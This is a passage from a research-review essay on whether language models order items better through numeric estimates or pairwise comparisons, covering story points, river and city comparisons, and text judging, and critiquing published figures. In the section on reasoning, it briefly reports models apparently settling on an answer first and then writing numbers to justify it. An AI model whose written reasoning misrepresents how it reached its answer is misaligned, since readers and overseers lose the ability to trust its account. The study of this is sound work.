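| Model | Spearman correlation | Accuracy it implies | Published derived accuracy | Published direct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.411 | 64.0% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.392 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 63.1% |
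| GPT-5 nano | 0.354 | 62.0% | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.347 | 61.8% | 58.7% | 55.6% |

The formula's estimate is within 4 points of the published accuracy for three of the models, but 11 points too low for DeepSeek. On clover alone, DeepSeek's correlation of 0.45 implies an accuracy of about 65%, but the published figure is 83.8%.

Other DeepSeek figures in the paper are also inconsistent. Its direct accuracy is 0.7341 on both clover and duracloud, which could be a coincidence but looks like a copying mistake. Two tables also give different correlations for the same DeepSeek test without examples. On clover, for instance, the Pearson correlation is 0.521 in one and 0.836 in the other. At temperature 0 the same prompts should give nearly the same answers, so the tables probably mix results from different runs or versions of the experiment. In the test with numeric examples,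 one column of Gemini's rank correlations is identical to a column of DeepSeek's for all 16 projects.

Mistakes like these have affected research on this dataset before. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), a replication study, re-examined GPT2SP, a program that predicts story points and had leading reported results. The study found a bug in the code that calculated the average error, and the bug may have made GPT2SP look more accurate than it was.

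### Did the program drop ties?

DeepSeek's accuracy would also be too high if the scoring program had left out ties instead of counting them as errors, as the paper's formula does. The published accuracies can help check this. A project with n items should have n pairs, so if ties are counted, every accuracy should be a whole number divided by n. For example, Gemini's direct accuracy on clover is 0.5807, which is 223 out of 384.

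For the largest projects, nearly any four-digit decimal fits some fraction, so the check is informative only for small projects. For the nine projects with fewer than 900 items, an accuracy would fit by chance less than one time in ten. The table shows how many of these nine accuracies fit.

| Model | Derived accuracies that fit | Direct accuracies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
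| GPT-5 nano | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

For Gemini and GPT-5 nano, the program seems to have kept tied pairs in most projects. It must have either counted ties as errors or treated them all as wins for the same side, which would be right about half the time. Neither rule gives the estimates an unfair advantage. If the program had given ties half credit, about half of the totals would have ended in .5, but none of the totals that fit does.

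For Kimi, however, the two methods were probably not scored on the same pairs. Most of its direct accuracies are consistent with the full number of pairs, but none of its derived ones are. Either dropping ties or dropping replies without a usable number would have this effect. DeepSeek's accuracies are rarely consistent with the full number for either method.

There is some reason to suspect that ties are responsible. Two of the researchers, Xiaoyin Xi and Zhe Yu, also worked on the earlier study by Khan and colleagues, which used the same kind of formula for its human ratings but in practice left ties out. Leaving them out made a large difference for one developer, who gave 2 points to six of the ten items. The developer's published score is 92%, from 22 correct pairs out of 24. Another 16 pairs were tied, and counting them as errors would lower the score to 55%.

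If the program did drop DeepSeek's ties, giving them half credit instead would erase its lead only if about 46% of the pairs were tied. That share is high but possible, since a model that gave 5 points to 60% of items, 3 points to 30% and 8 points to 10% would tie on 46% of random pairs. The Spearman correlation also suggests that dropped ties could account for the lead, because it implies an accuracy of 63.4% for DeepSeek's estimates, almost the same as the model's direct accuracy. The largest gap in the study could therefore be mostly an artifact of scoring.

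The other three models are better evidence that estimates beat comparisons here. The accuracies implied by their correlations don't depend on how the program handled ties, and they still exceed the direct accuracies by about 1 point for GPT-5 nano and 6 points for Kimi and Gemini. Shetty and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone could rescore the estimates under each rule for ties. Measuring how much of the remaining gap comes from position bias would require new comparisons with the items in reverse order.

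## What an accuracy gap implies about an internal number

Shetty and colleagues found that models ordered backlog items more accurately when they estimated each item separately than when they compared items, and suggest that models may use an internal number to make the comparisons. The suggestion may be right, but the accuracy gap is poor evidence for it, because the simplest version of the idea predicts no gap.

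Suppose that DeepSeek forms a latent magnitude for each item, reports it when asked for story points, and picks the item with the larger magnitude when asked to compare two. Its comparisons would then match the order of its estimates on every pair, even where the estimates are wrong, and both accuracies would be 74.3%. Comparisons might do slightly better, because they could distinguish magnitudes that round to the same number of story points. But DeepSeek's comparisons were right only 63.1% of the time, so either the comparison loses information that the estimates keep, or it uses something other than these magnitudes.

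The estimates show that reading each item alone gives the model enough information to order about three quarters of the pairs correctly. But the estimates come from the pointwise prompt, so they don't show how the model processes a pairwise one. Equal accuracies wouldn't have shown this either, because two unrelated methods can both be right 74% of the time.

The calculations below use DeepSeek's gap, the widest in the study, as a worked example. The way the program scored ties may have inflated this gap, but Kimi's narrower gap gives similar results.

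### Three explanations for the same gap

It helps to begin by treating all pairs as equally hard. One possibility is then that the model forms its magnitudes afresh for each prompt, and does so less precisely when it has two items to read. In Thurstone's model, the chance of getting a pair right is Φ(d/s), where d is the true gap between the items and s is the standard deviation of the error in the judged gap. For the two accuracies,

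Φ(0.65) = 0.743 and Φ(0.33) = 0.631

The true gap d is the same for both prompts, so s must be about twice as large when the model compares. At temperature 0, this "noise" is the error that a particular item produces in a particular prompt, not variation between runs.

A contrast effect, where a large item makes the one beside it look smaller, could not double the noise by itself. If the errors in the separate estimates are unrelated, the strongest possible contrast would multiply s by only √2, and accuracy would fall to 68% rather than 63%. For accuracy to fall to 63%, the magnitudes themselves would also have to be less accurate.

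Another possibility, already raised for Kimi, is that the model has the same magnitudes for both prompts but guesses by position on some pairs, and is right on half of those. If g is the share of pairs on which the model guesses,

0.743 × (1 − g) + 0.5 × g = 0.631

and g is 0.112 / 0.243, or 46%. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use the same mixture to describe models' choices. Whenever the model doesn't guess, they assume that its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

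In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Mistral-7B almost always named the second number and scored exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe, a simple predictor trained on the model's hidden states, identified the larger number 96% of the time. The hidden states therefore contained information about which number was larger, but the model's answers made almost no use of it.

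The remaining explanation is that the model compares items without using their magnitudes. It might follow a surface cue, such as which item has the longer description, that happens to be right for 63% of pairs. The model could still hold a good magnitude for each item and use it only when asked for a number. Lehmann and colleagues found that such cues, including fame and word associations, sway comparisons of rivers, cities and other things.

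These explanations can also combine. A model might follow a cue on some pairs, guess on others and compare magnitudes on the rest, and still produce the same two accuracies as a model that does only one of these.

### How often the two kinds of answer should agree

Internal consistency separates some of these explanations, and measuring it takes no new answers from the models, only a count over the answers that the researchers already collected. If DeepSeek compares its own numbers on 54% of pairs and guesses on 46%, its comparisons match the order of its estimates on all of the 54% and on half of the rest:

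0.54 + 0.46 / 2 = 0.77

Under the other two explanations, the comparisons can go wrong on different pairs from the estimates. If the errors are independent, the two methods agree only when both are right or both are wrong:

0.743 × 0.631 + 0.257 × 0.369 = 0.56

The same calculations for Kimi give 77% and 52%. Differences this large would be obvious even in a project with a few hundred pairs.

A measured value between these figures would be harder to interpret, because the assumptions behind them are strict. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent when the same model reads the same text. If a comparison contained all the error of the two separate estimates, plus enough new error to double the total, agreement would be about 70%. A cue that influences both the comparisons and the estimates can also raise agreement. For example, a model that associates longer descriptions with more work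 may give them more story points.

Pairs also differ in difficulty, which slightly raises agreement between the two methods because both tend to get the easy pairs right. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution, independent errors give 59% agreement rather than 56%.

Guessing is more complicated, because models seem to guess more often when the two items are close. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had models judge which of two school texts is easier to understand, and then swapped their order. GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice for 96% of the pairs that teachers had placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly reports that models judging answers to questions often made unstable choices when they had to pick between two answers with nearly equal scores.

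This matters because guessing on close pairs lowers accuracy only slightly. If the estimates are right on only 55% of such pairs, replacing them with coin flips lowers accuracy there by 5 points rather than 24. Position would therefore have to decide far more than 46% of pairs to bring DeepSeek down to 63.1%. If gaps and errors are normally distributed, it would have to decide the 68% of pairs that are closest by the model's own magnitudes, and agreement would fall from 77% to about 66%.

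Agreement near 77% would be strong evidence against independent errors, and agreement near 56% would be strong evidence against the idea that the model compares its own numbers and sometimes guesses. At 65% or 70%, several explanations would remain possible.

### Asking again in the other order

Showing each pair in both orders would reveal positional guessing, but counting changed choices may not distinguish it from noisier magnitudes. A model that guesses by position on 46% of pairs will change its choice on all of them when the items swap places. With noisier magnitudes, if the errors in the two orders are independent, the model will change its choice on 2 × 0.631 × 0.369, or 47%, of pairs.

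Positional guessing and independent errors change a model's choices in different directions when the items are swapped. A positional guesser's changes always favor the same position, while independent errors favor the item listed first about as often as the one listed second. A cue such as description length produces no changes, because swapping the items doesn't alter it.

In Brocai and Becker's tests on the school texts, GPT-5.4-nano changed its choice on 22% of pairs when the two texts swapped positions, and GPT-5.4-mini did so on 20%. GPT-5.4-mini chose the first text in 97% of those cases, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4-nano. Positional preference can therefore account for almost all of GPT-5.4-mini's changes but only a small part of GPT-5.4-nano's.

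A strong positional preference doesn't rule out a latent magnitude. GPT-5.4-mini's changes were concentrated on close pairs, as one would expect if the model relies on position when it can barely distinguish the two texts.

### Whether larger gaps are easier

A distance effect could distinguish noisy magnitudes from a cue that has nothing to do with size. If DeepSeek's comparisons use noisy magnitudes and are right 63% of the time at some typical gap, they should be right about 75% of the time at twice that gap and 91% at four times that gap. If they use a cue unrelated to the size of the gap, accuracy would stay at 63%.

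Positional guessing on a random 46% of pairs would produce a different curve. The model would get half of those pairs wrong however large the gap is, so accuracy could never rise above 77%. Accuracy has no such ceiling if the model guesses only on close pairs.

However, a distance effect can also arise without any comparison of magnitudes, as it can when people compare cities by their landmarks and airports. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models which of two measurements is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. Accuracy fell as the two measurements got closer, as it would if the models converted both to a common scale and compared them imprecisely.

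Two crude cues, which measurement has the larger number and which has the larger unit, regardless of how much larger, predicted the models' preferences better than the true difference did. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the cues explained 82% of the variation in the model's preferences, and the true difference explained 69%. Among the closest pairs, the cues explained 76% and the true difference only 2%. The cues usually favor the same answer when two lengths are far apart and usually conflict when they are close. Accuracy therefore rises with distance, even though neither cue measures distance.

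Story points could have the same problem, since tasks that take far more work probably tend to have longer descriptions. A distance effect is evidence against cues unrelated to size, but few plausible cues are of that kind.

### Preferences that go in circles

If a model chooses by comparing a single set of magnitudes without error, its choices can't form a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. One circle is weak evidence against a single set, since choosing at random on all three pairs produces one a quarter of the time. A circle that persists over many repetitions is stronger evidence.

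If a model compares items by adding independent noise of the same kind to one fixed score per item, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Mixing in random guesses moves all three figures toward 50% by the same proportion, so the condition still holds.

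Chawla and colleagues tested this with seven models that compared city populations and isotope half-lives, among other things. The violations were larger than one fixed scale with independent noise allows, even when the researchers held wording and order constant. That counts against a single stable magnitude for each item, but a model might still form a different magnitude for a city depending on what it is comparing the city with. The researchers note that their method can't distinguish several stable orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

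If a model's choices never form a circle, such as ranking city A above B, B above C, and C above A, this suggests that the model uses one scale, but that scale may not be population. A model that always picked the more famous city would never contradict itself, because fame also puts the cities in a single order.

### Changing the magnitude directly

The tests so far infer the model's method from its answers. A causal intervention instead involves changing a hidden state to see whether the answer changes as predicted. Finding a magnitude in the hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it to answer, because a model can encode a property without its output depending on it, as *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) points out.

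In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) show how such a test works for numbers written in the prompt. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. They took part of the hidden state the model had computed for 60 and 10 and inserted it while the model was processing 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, as if the first number were larger, but it still gave that number as 3 rather than 60. Changing the hidden state along a single direction that tracks a number's size often had the same effect.

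The equivalent test for story points would raise the internal magnitude of one backlog item and leave the prompt unchanged. The model should then choose that item more often if its comparisons use the magnitude, but not if they use the length of the description. Story points are harder to test than written numbers because the model has to work out the effort from the text. Interventions in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) come closer to this case because they reversed models' comparisons of named things whose values don't appear in the prompt.

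An intervention can change a model's answer without targeting the internal number. Sasaki and colleagues also shifted models' answers by intervening on hidden states, but they changed the representations of the two cues. If the direction a researcher changes encodes both fame and population, a reversed answer doesn't reveal which one the model was using.

### When comparisons win instead

Comparisons that are more accurate than a model's written estimates must use something that those estimates leave out, but they don't rule out an internal number. Shah and colleagues discuss the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data measure. If a model compared two items using only the numbers it would have written down, and picking the larger number is the best use of them, its comparisons could not be more accurate than the order of those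 numbers.

When a model compares two answers, it could be using a finer version of the same magnitude it reports as a number. If the model's internal magnitudes for two answers are 7.4 and 7.1, it may write 7 for both but still pick the first when it compares them.

GPT-5's scores seem to lose information this way. When Landesberg asked it for scores from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Lost detail may also be why its comparisons were 20 percentage points more accurate than its scores on 7,000 other pairs. But a tie already counts as half correct, so ties could explain the whole gap only if at least 40% of those pairs tied.

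The probabilities behind a score can recover some of the lost detail. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), taking the model's most probable score produced the most ties, but the probability-weighted score could often still pick out the better response. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined probability-weighted scores on a finer scale with a method for settling ambiguous comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Some of the original conflict therefore came from how the researchers read out the model's judgments.

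Rounding can turn a difference between two magnitudes into a tie, but it can't reverse their order. If rounding were the only problem with the estimates, comparisons would agree with them on every untied pair and would be more accurate only on ties. An accuracy advantage on untied pairs would mean that the estimates contain some other error, or that the comparisons use different information.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts, with figures based on DeepSeek's accuracies.

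| Explanation | Agreement with own estimates | Effect of swapping the order | Accuracy as the true gap grows | Effect of changing an item's magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier magnitudes when comparing | 56% with independent errors, about 70% with shared ones | Changed choices favor neither position | Rises toward 100% | Can change the choice |
| Same magnitudes, with guesses by position | 77%, or about 66% with guesses only on close pairs | Changed choices favor one position | Levels off at 77%, unless guesses are only on close pairs | Can change the choice where position doesn't decide |
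| A cue unrelated to size | 56%, or more if the cue also affects the estimates | None | Stays at 63% | None |
| Same magnitudes, rounded in the estimates (comparisons win) | 100% of untied pairs | None | Rises toward 100% | Can change both kinds of answer |

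## Comparing rivers, cities and mountains: known values against surface cues

Lehmann and colleagues reported how often a model's comparisons agree with its own estimates, which Shetty and colleagues did not. They used quantities with a known true value, such as the length of a river, and also found that models order pairs more accurately through separate estimates than through direct comparisons. When comparing directly, models often picked the item they had given the smaller number, and the researchers tried to work out what the models were using instead of their estimates.

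### Ten quantities and ten models

The true values come from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They cover building and mountain heights, city and country populations, river lengths, stadium capacities, university enrollments, celebrities' social media follower counts, the heat of chili peppers and the atomic numbers of chemical elements. Most sets contain the roughly 1,000 items whose pages get the most views. The smaller sets contain 196 countries, 118 elements and 45 peppers.

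The researchers gave each item two random partners, one from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half. This made 392 pairs of countries, and with twelve prompts per pair, each model made 4,704 country comparisons. Few web pages compare any given pair directly, so a model can rarely answer with a comparison memorized from its training text.

The ten models come from the Llama3, OLMo2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, which anyone can download. They have between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and all are small or old by the standards of December 2026. The researchers told the models to answer as briefly as possible, which discouraged them from reasoning in writing. For the numeric estimates, they asked about each item in three wordings and kept the answer with the lowest perplexity, the one the model was most confident in.

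### Better estimates, worse comparisons

Lehmann and colleagues plot the accuracies as bar charts without exact figures, but they report that derived accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than direct accuracy, and that the smallest models' comparisons were barely better than guessing. Direct accuracy rose with model size, but derived accuracy didn't always. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ordered more pairs correctly through their estimates than some much larger models, even though those larger models were better at direct comparison.

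The researchers conclude that larger models compare better because they use their knowledge better, not because they have more of it. Llama3-8B is weak evidence for this. It often failed to give a number, and the researchers dropped those samples. If it failed mostly on items where its knowledge was poor, the remaining items would make its knowledge look better than it was. Mistral-7B is better evidence because it nearly always gave a number.

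Whether the larger models have more knowledge also depends on the measure. Their estimates tended to be slightly closer to the true values, even where they didn't order more pairs correctly than the smaller models.

### Three cues

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether three surface cues might sway a comparison. One is the order of the two items in the prompt. Another is popularity, since a model might pick the more familiar city as the larger, as people sometimes do. They measured popularity by page views, but a closer measure for a language model would be how often each item appears in its training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) links that frequency to the model OLMo's judgments of which of two things is more popular. Because page views only approximate it, the experiment may understate the effect of popularity.

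The remaining cue is word association. If a river's name tends to occur near words like "longest", a model might choose it for that reason alone. To measure this, the researchers used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. For each quantity they averaged the embeddings of five adjectives for high values, giving v⁺, and of five for low values, giving v⁻. An item with embedding e then scores

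association(e) = cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻)

where cos is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. By this measure, the Red Fort in Delhi (33 meters) looks taller than the Colonius, a 266-meter tower in Cologne, and the jalapeño looks hotter than Pepper X, which is about 150 times as hot.

Neither popularity nor word association is a good guide to these quantities. Always choosing the more popular item would be right for 68% of country pairs, 61% of river pairs and 50% of building pairs, but only 24% of chemical element pairs, because the well-known elements tend to be light. Averaged over the ten quantities, choosing by popularity would be right about 57% of the time, and choosing by word association about 56%.

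### Separating the cues

The cues overlap with each other and with the truth. Mount Everest is famous, its name occurs near "tallest", and it is in fact the tallest mountain, so choosing it proves little. To separate the cues, Lehmann and colleagues sorted the comparisons by four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the larger item the more popular one?
- Does it come first in the prompt?
- Does it have the higher association score?
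- Do the model's own estimates put the pair in the right order?

The answers define 16 groups. The researchers found the smallest group and drew the same number of comparisons from each of the others, so that every combination was equally common. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue, which is the model's accuracy when the cue favors the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue favors the wrong one:

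RR = P(correct | cue favors the right answer) / P(correct | cue favors the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. For order, they report the larger of RR and 1/RR, because some models favor the second item.

The last two columns below convert the ratios into accuracies, assuming for illustration that the model gets half of the balanced comparisons right. At a higher overall accuracy, the same ratio would mean a larger difference.

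| Cue | Risk ratio | Accuracy when the cue is right | Accuracy when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, for Qwen3-1.7B | almost 2 | 67% | 33% |
| Own estimates, for the largest models | about 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 | 52% to 56% | 48% to 44% |
| Word association | about 1.05 to 1.15 | 51% to 53% | 49% to 47% |

Order was the strongest surface cue for every model. For most of the small and medium-sized ones, it mattered more than whether the model's own estimates were right.

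Order can also explain better than the other cues why comparisons did worse than estimates. Suppose a model's estimates rank 80% of pairs correctly. If order decided a third of its comparisons, as in the first row of the table, and the model followed its estimates on the rest, its direct accuracy would be 70%. If popularity instead decided 11% of them, the most that the popularity ratio implies here, accuracy would fall only to about 77%, because popularity affects fewer choices and favors the correct answer slightly more than half the time.

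The ratio for the model's own estimates is harder to interpret. The balanced set is built so that the estimates order exactly half of the pairs correctly. A model that always followed its estimates would therefore get that half right and the other half wrong, and a ratio of 1.5 is far from that. But the balanced set contains many more misordered pairs than a normal sample would, and these are probably mostly close pairs or obscure items, where the estimates are least reliable.

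Difficulty could also inflate the ratio. A model's estimates and comparisons are both more likely to be right on easy pairs, even if the comparisons don't use the estimates. The researchers balanced the cues but not the true gap between the items. They calculated that a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the estimates and the comparisons by a ratio of more than 2 to explain the whole effect, so difficulty probably explains only part of it.

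Balancing also discards a lot of data. For countries, only 77 to 288 of about 4,700 comparisons remained per model. Several of the remaining totals, including 77 and 90, aren't multiples of 16, so the 16 groups can't all have been the same size. Among the larger sets, only the celebrity set has this problem, and only for OLMo2-1B, where 84 of 19,152 comparisons remained. For cities, at least 4,800 comparisons remained for every model.

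### Predicting choices without the estimates

The researchers then checked how well the cues alone could predict a model's choices. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that estimates the probability of one of two outcomes from a few inputs. The inputs were whether the first item was the more popular one and whether it had the higher association score. The regression could also account for a general preference for the first or second position. They fitted a separate regression for each model, wording and quantity, and tested it on held-back comparisons.

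On average, the regression predicted between 59% of choices (for Llama3-1B) and 70% (for OLMo2-7B). For the smallest models, it predicted choices better than the model's own estimates did. The share of choices that a model's estimates predict is its internal consistency, so the two 1B models must have had an internal consistency below about 60%, where chance is 50%. For the larger models, the estimates predicted choices better, but the regression remained competitive, at 64% or 65% for the three largest.

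This test favors the regression, because only the regression can learn a model's bias toward one position. If a model chose by position on 60% of pairs and by its own estimates on the other 40%, position would predict 80% of its choices and the estimates 70%. The estimates would predict fewer choices even though the model often used them. Adding them to the regression would have shown how much they contribute after controlling for position.

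Lehmann and colleagues also classified each choice by which predictions it matched.

| Matches the model's estimates | Matches the cue regression | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model used its numerical knowledge |
| Yes | Yes | Either is possible |
| No | Yes | The model followed surface cues |
| No | No | Noise or an unknown cue |

When the cues and a model's own estimates disagreed, the 1B models more often followed the cues, while the larger models mostly followed their estimates. Few choices matched neither the cues nor the estimates, except in the smallest model. The researchers infer that noise and unknown cues play little part.

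That inference is weaker than it looks because each pair allows only two choices. If the two predictions agree on half of the pairs, a model choosing at random will match at least one prediction 75% of the time. Choices were also mostly right when they followed the estimates against the cues, and mostly wrong when they followed the cues against the estimates, but this adds little. The estimates are usually right, so choices that go against them will usually be wrong, whatever produced those choices.

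The researchers got better evidence by taking the choices that matched both predictions and rerunning those prompts with the two items in reverse order. In larger models such as OLMo2-32B, about 30% of the choices stayed the same even though the regression now predicted the other item, and about half still matched both predictions. In several smaller models, especially OLMo2-7B, many choices switched to the other item, as the regression predicted. The smaller models had seemed to use their numeric estimates on those pairs, but their choices depended on the order of the items.

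### Do larger models know when to trust their numbers?

The study's most ambitious claim is that larger models use their numerical knowledge when it is reliable and surface cues when it isn't. To test this, the researchers looked only at pairs for which the model's estimates and the cue-based regression gave different answers. They compared the pairs where the model's choice matched its estimates with those where it matched the cues.

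They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by a typical standard deviation within the groups. For the gap between a pair's two estimates (on a logarithmic scale), d was about 0.04 for the 1B models and 0.79 for the 32B models. If both groups follow bell curves, a d of 0.79 means that a random pair from the first group has a wider gap than a random pair from the second about 71% of the time. A d of 0.04 lowers this to 51%, so the width of the gap hardly mattered for the smallest models.

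Similarly, the large models tended to follow the cues when their estimates were unreliable, either far from the truth or very different across the three wordings. Lehmann and colleagues describe this as a more principled choice of strategy and suggest that larger models are developing a "meta-cognitive capability", a sense of what they know.

However, a model could produce the same pattern without choosing a strategy. Suppose it always compares two noisy latent magnitudes, as in Thurstone's model, and adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the item listed first. Suppose also that the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1.

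| True gap | Accuracy if the larger item is first | Accuracy if it is second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 93% |

Position would matter a great deal for close pairs and very little for distant ones, so choices that contradict the estimates would cluster among close pairs. They would also be common for items that the model knows poorly, because its estimates for those items change with the wording of the question and will often disagree with a comparison even if both come from the same process.

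In these results, the comparisons of larger models depend more on the size of the gap. If a model relied only on position, the gap would have no effect. The results don't show that the model assesses its own reliability, and Lehmann and colleagues note that this part of their analysis is descriptive and doesn't identify causes.

### Choices that favor the estimates

The study's design probably widened the gap between derived and direct accuracy. The researchers kept the most confident of three estimates for each item. Direct accuracy, by contrast, is an average over all twelve comparison prompts, including the ones that worked badly. If the researchers had kept each model's most confident comparison, or taken a majority vote over the twelve, much of the effect of order might have canceled out.

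Half of those prompts asked for the smaller item. Models tended to be less accurate on these, although the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B. The numeric prompts had no reversed version.

When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the true value, which also makes the estimates look more accurate. They adopted this rule because some replies also named a year or gave the value in more than one unit, but applying it requires already knowing the answer.

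For cities, the numeric prompts asked for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparisons asked only which city had the larger population. One city can have more people than another within its limits but fewer in its metropolitan area, so a model could give two correct answers that count as inconsistent. Asking for metropolitan populations might also lower derived accuracy if Wikidata's figures cover only the city itself.

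These features make the size of the gap uncertain, and readers can't correct for them from the bar charts. But the features can't easily explain the strong effect of order, since the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

### Reasoning before the answer

If a model writes down both values before it compares them, its choice should almost always agree with those values. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with the three Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before they answer. The models could use up to 1,024 tokens, and only 1% to 2% of comparisons ended without a usable answer.

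Direct accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average. Internal consistency rose by almost as much but stayed well short of 100%. The effects of order, popularity and word association became negligible for the 8B and 32B models, though order still had a strong effect on Qwen3-1.7B.

The researchers read a sample of the reasoning to find out why. Sometimes a model skipped the reasoning or used a rule of thumb instead of numbers. In many cases, the model appeared to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. For example, when Qwen3-32B compared the rivers Breg and Krka, it wrote that the Krka was a bit longer before giving a length for either. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the model could already have compared two latent magnitudes.

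In other cases, including all three examples that the researchers print in full, the numbers in the reasoning differed from the model's earlier estimates. All three questions asked for the smaller item.

| Item | True value | Separate estimate | Number in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Davis | 979 m | 2,160 m | 1,482 m |
| Grand Colombier | 1,534 m | 1,686 m | 1,547 m |
| Dragon's Breath pepper | 2.48 million | 1.0 million | 2.5 million |
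| Trinidad Scorpion Butch T pepper | 1.46 million | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| Breg | 49 km | 120 km | about 30 km |
| Krka | 73 km | 76 km | about 70 km |

The figures for peppers are in Scoville heat units. In each pair, the separate estimates give the wrong order, the numbers in the reasoning give the right one, and the model's final choice followed the reasoning. All three choices count as inconsistent because the researchers collected the separate estimates without reasoning. So the consistency figures for reasoning models count a choice as inconsistent both when the model ignores its own numbers and when it uses more accurate numbers than its separate estimates.

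Lehmann and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly changes which signal a model follows, not the quality of its numbers. But they didn't ask for the estimates again, so the quality couldn't have changed. Work on recalling single facts suggests that reasoning would have improved the estimates. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has stored but can't produce directly from facts it hasn't stored. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts and less than 20% of the others.

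*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations for why reasoning helps with questions that need no logical steps. The extra tokens give the model more computation, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Both should help whether the model is estimating one river's length or comparing two. A fair test would therefore allow reasoning in both prompts. Otherwise, part of the 5-to-9-point gain may come from better recall rather than better comparison.

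### Stronger models and other quantities

Lehmann and colleagues tested no model larger than 32B, so later work on stronger models is relevant even where the tasks differ. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 put every pair of historical events in the right order. With five events, it got the whole sequence right only about half the time, and did better when the events were further apart. Ordering well-known events is an easy test, but the result shows that the 1B models' near-chance accuracy on direct comparison isn't typical of all models.

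Fame can still mislead stronger models. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave models multiple-choice questions and varied only the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 67.3% of the time when every wrong answer was less famous than the right one, and 58.7% of the time when every wrong answer was more famous. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 64.6% and 55.4%.

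These drops in accuracy are better evidence than the paper's main measure, a negative correlation between answering correctly and choosing a famous option. When the right answer is always the least famous option, every mistake means choosing a more famous one, so even random guessing would produce a negative correlation. Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model, was about as accurate with less famous wrong answers (44.9%) as with more famous ones (45.5%).

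Abdallah and colleagues found that, as with the rivers, models could produce the right answer and still fail to pick it from a set of options. They took questions that five open models had answered correctly without seeing any options, then showed the same models options in which every wrong answer was more famous than the right one. The models chose the right answer only 52% of the time.

The result for rivers and cities may depend on people having written these quantities down. Training text often states how long a river is, but it rarely compares that river with another one picked at random. The model may therefore have read the answer to a pointwise prompt many times, but for a pairwise prompt it has to recall two values and compare them, within a few tokens if it can't reason first. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) also gives evidence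 that training text influences how models learn to compare, using nine quantities that include film box office takings and university endowments.

When no number is on record, pairwise comparison could have the advantage instead. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) reports that models can order political parties' positions even when they can't place the parties on a scale. The paper contrasts this with river lengths and city populations, which have recorded values that a model can fail to use. It studies how much weight parties give to an issue, which researchers have to code because ordinary text doesn't state it as a number.

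## Judging texts: when comparison wins and when it does not

Nobody has recorded how negative a campaign advertisement is or how good a chatbot's answer is. If direct estimates beat comparisons for rivers and cities because models had stored the numbers, comparisons should do better on texts. They often do, but the result depends heavily on how researchers turn a model's judgment of one text into a number.

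### Political texts

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* tested five open models on judging three traits: how much fear about immigration a survey answer expresses, how negative a campaign advertisement is, and how much a speaker in a congressional hearing is grandstanding rather than seeking information. In the pointwise prompts, the models rated each text from 1 to 9, and the paper used the probability-weighted score instead of the rating the model would have written. In the pairwise prompts, the models chose between two texts, shown in both orders, and the paper fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the choices.

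The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ranking for four of the models, first for estimates and then for comparisons. Each prompt contained five worked examples.

| Model | Fear about immigration | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.61 / 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
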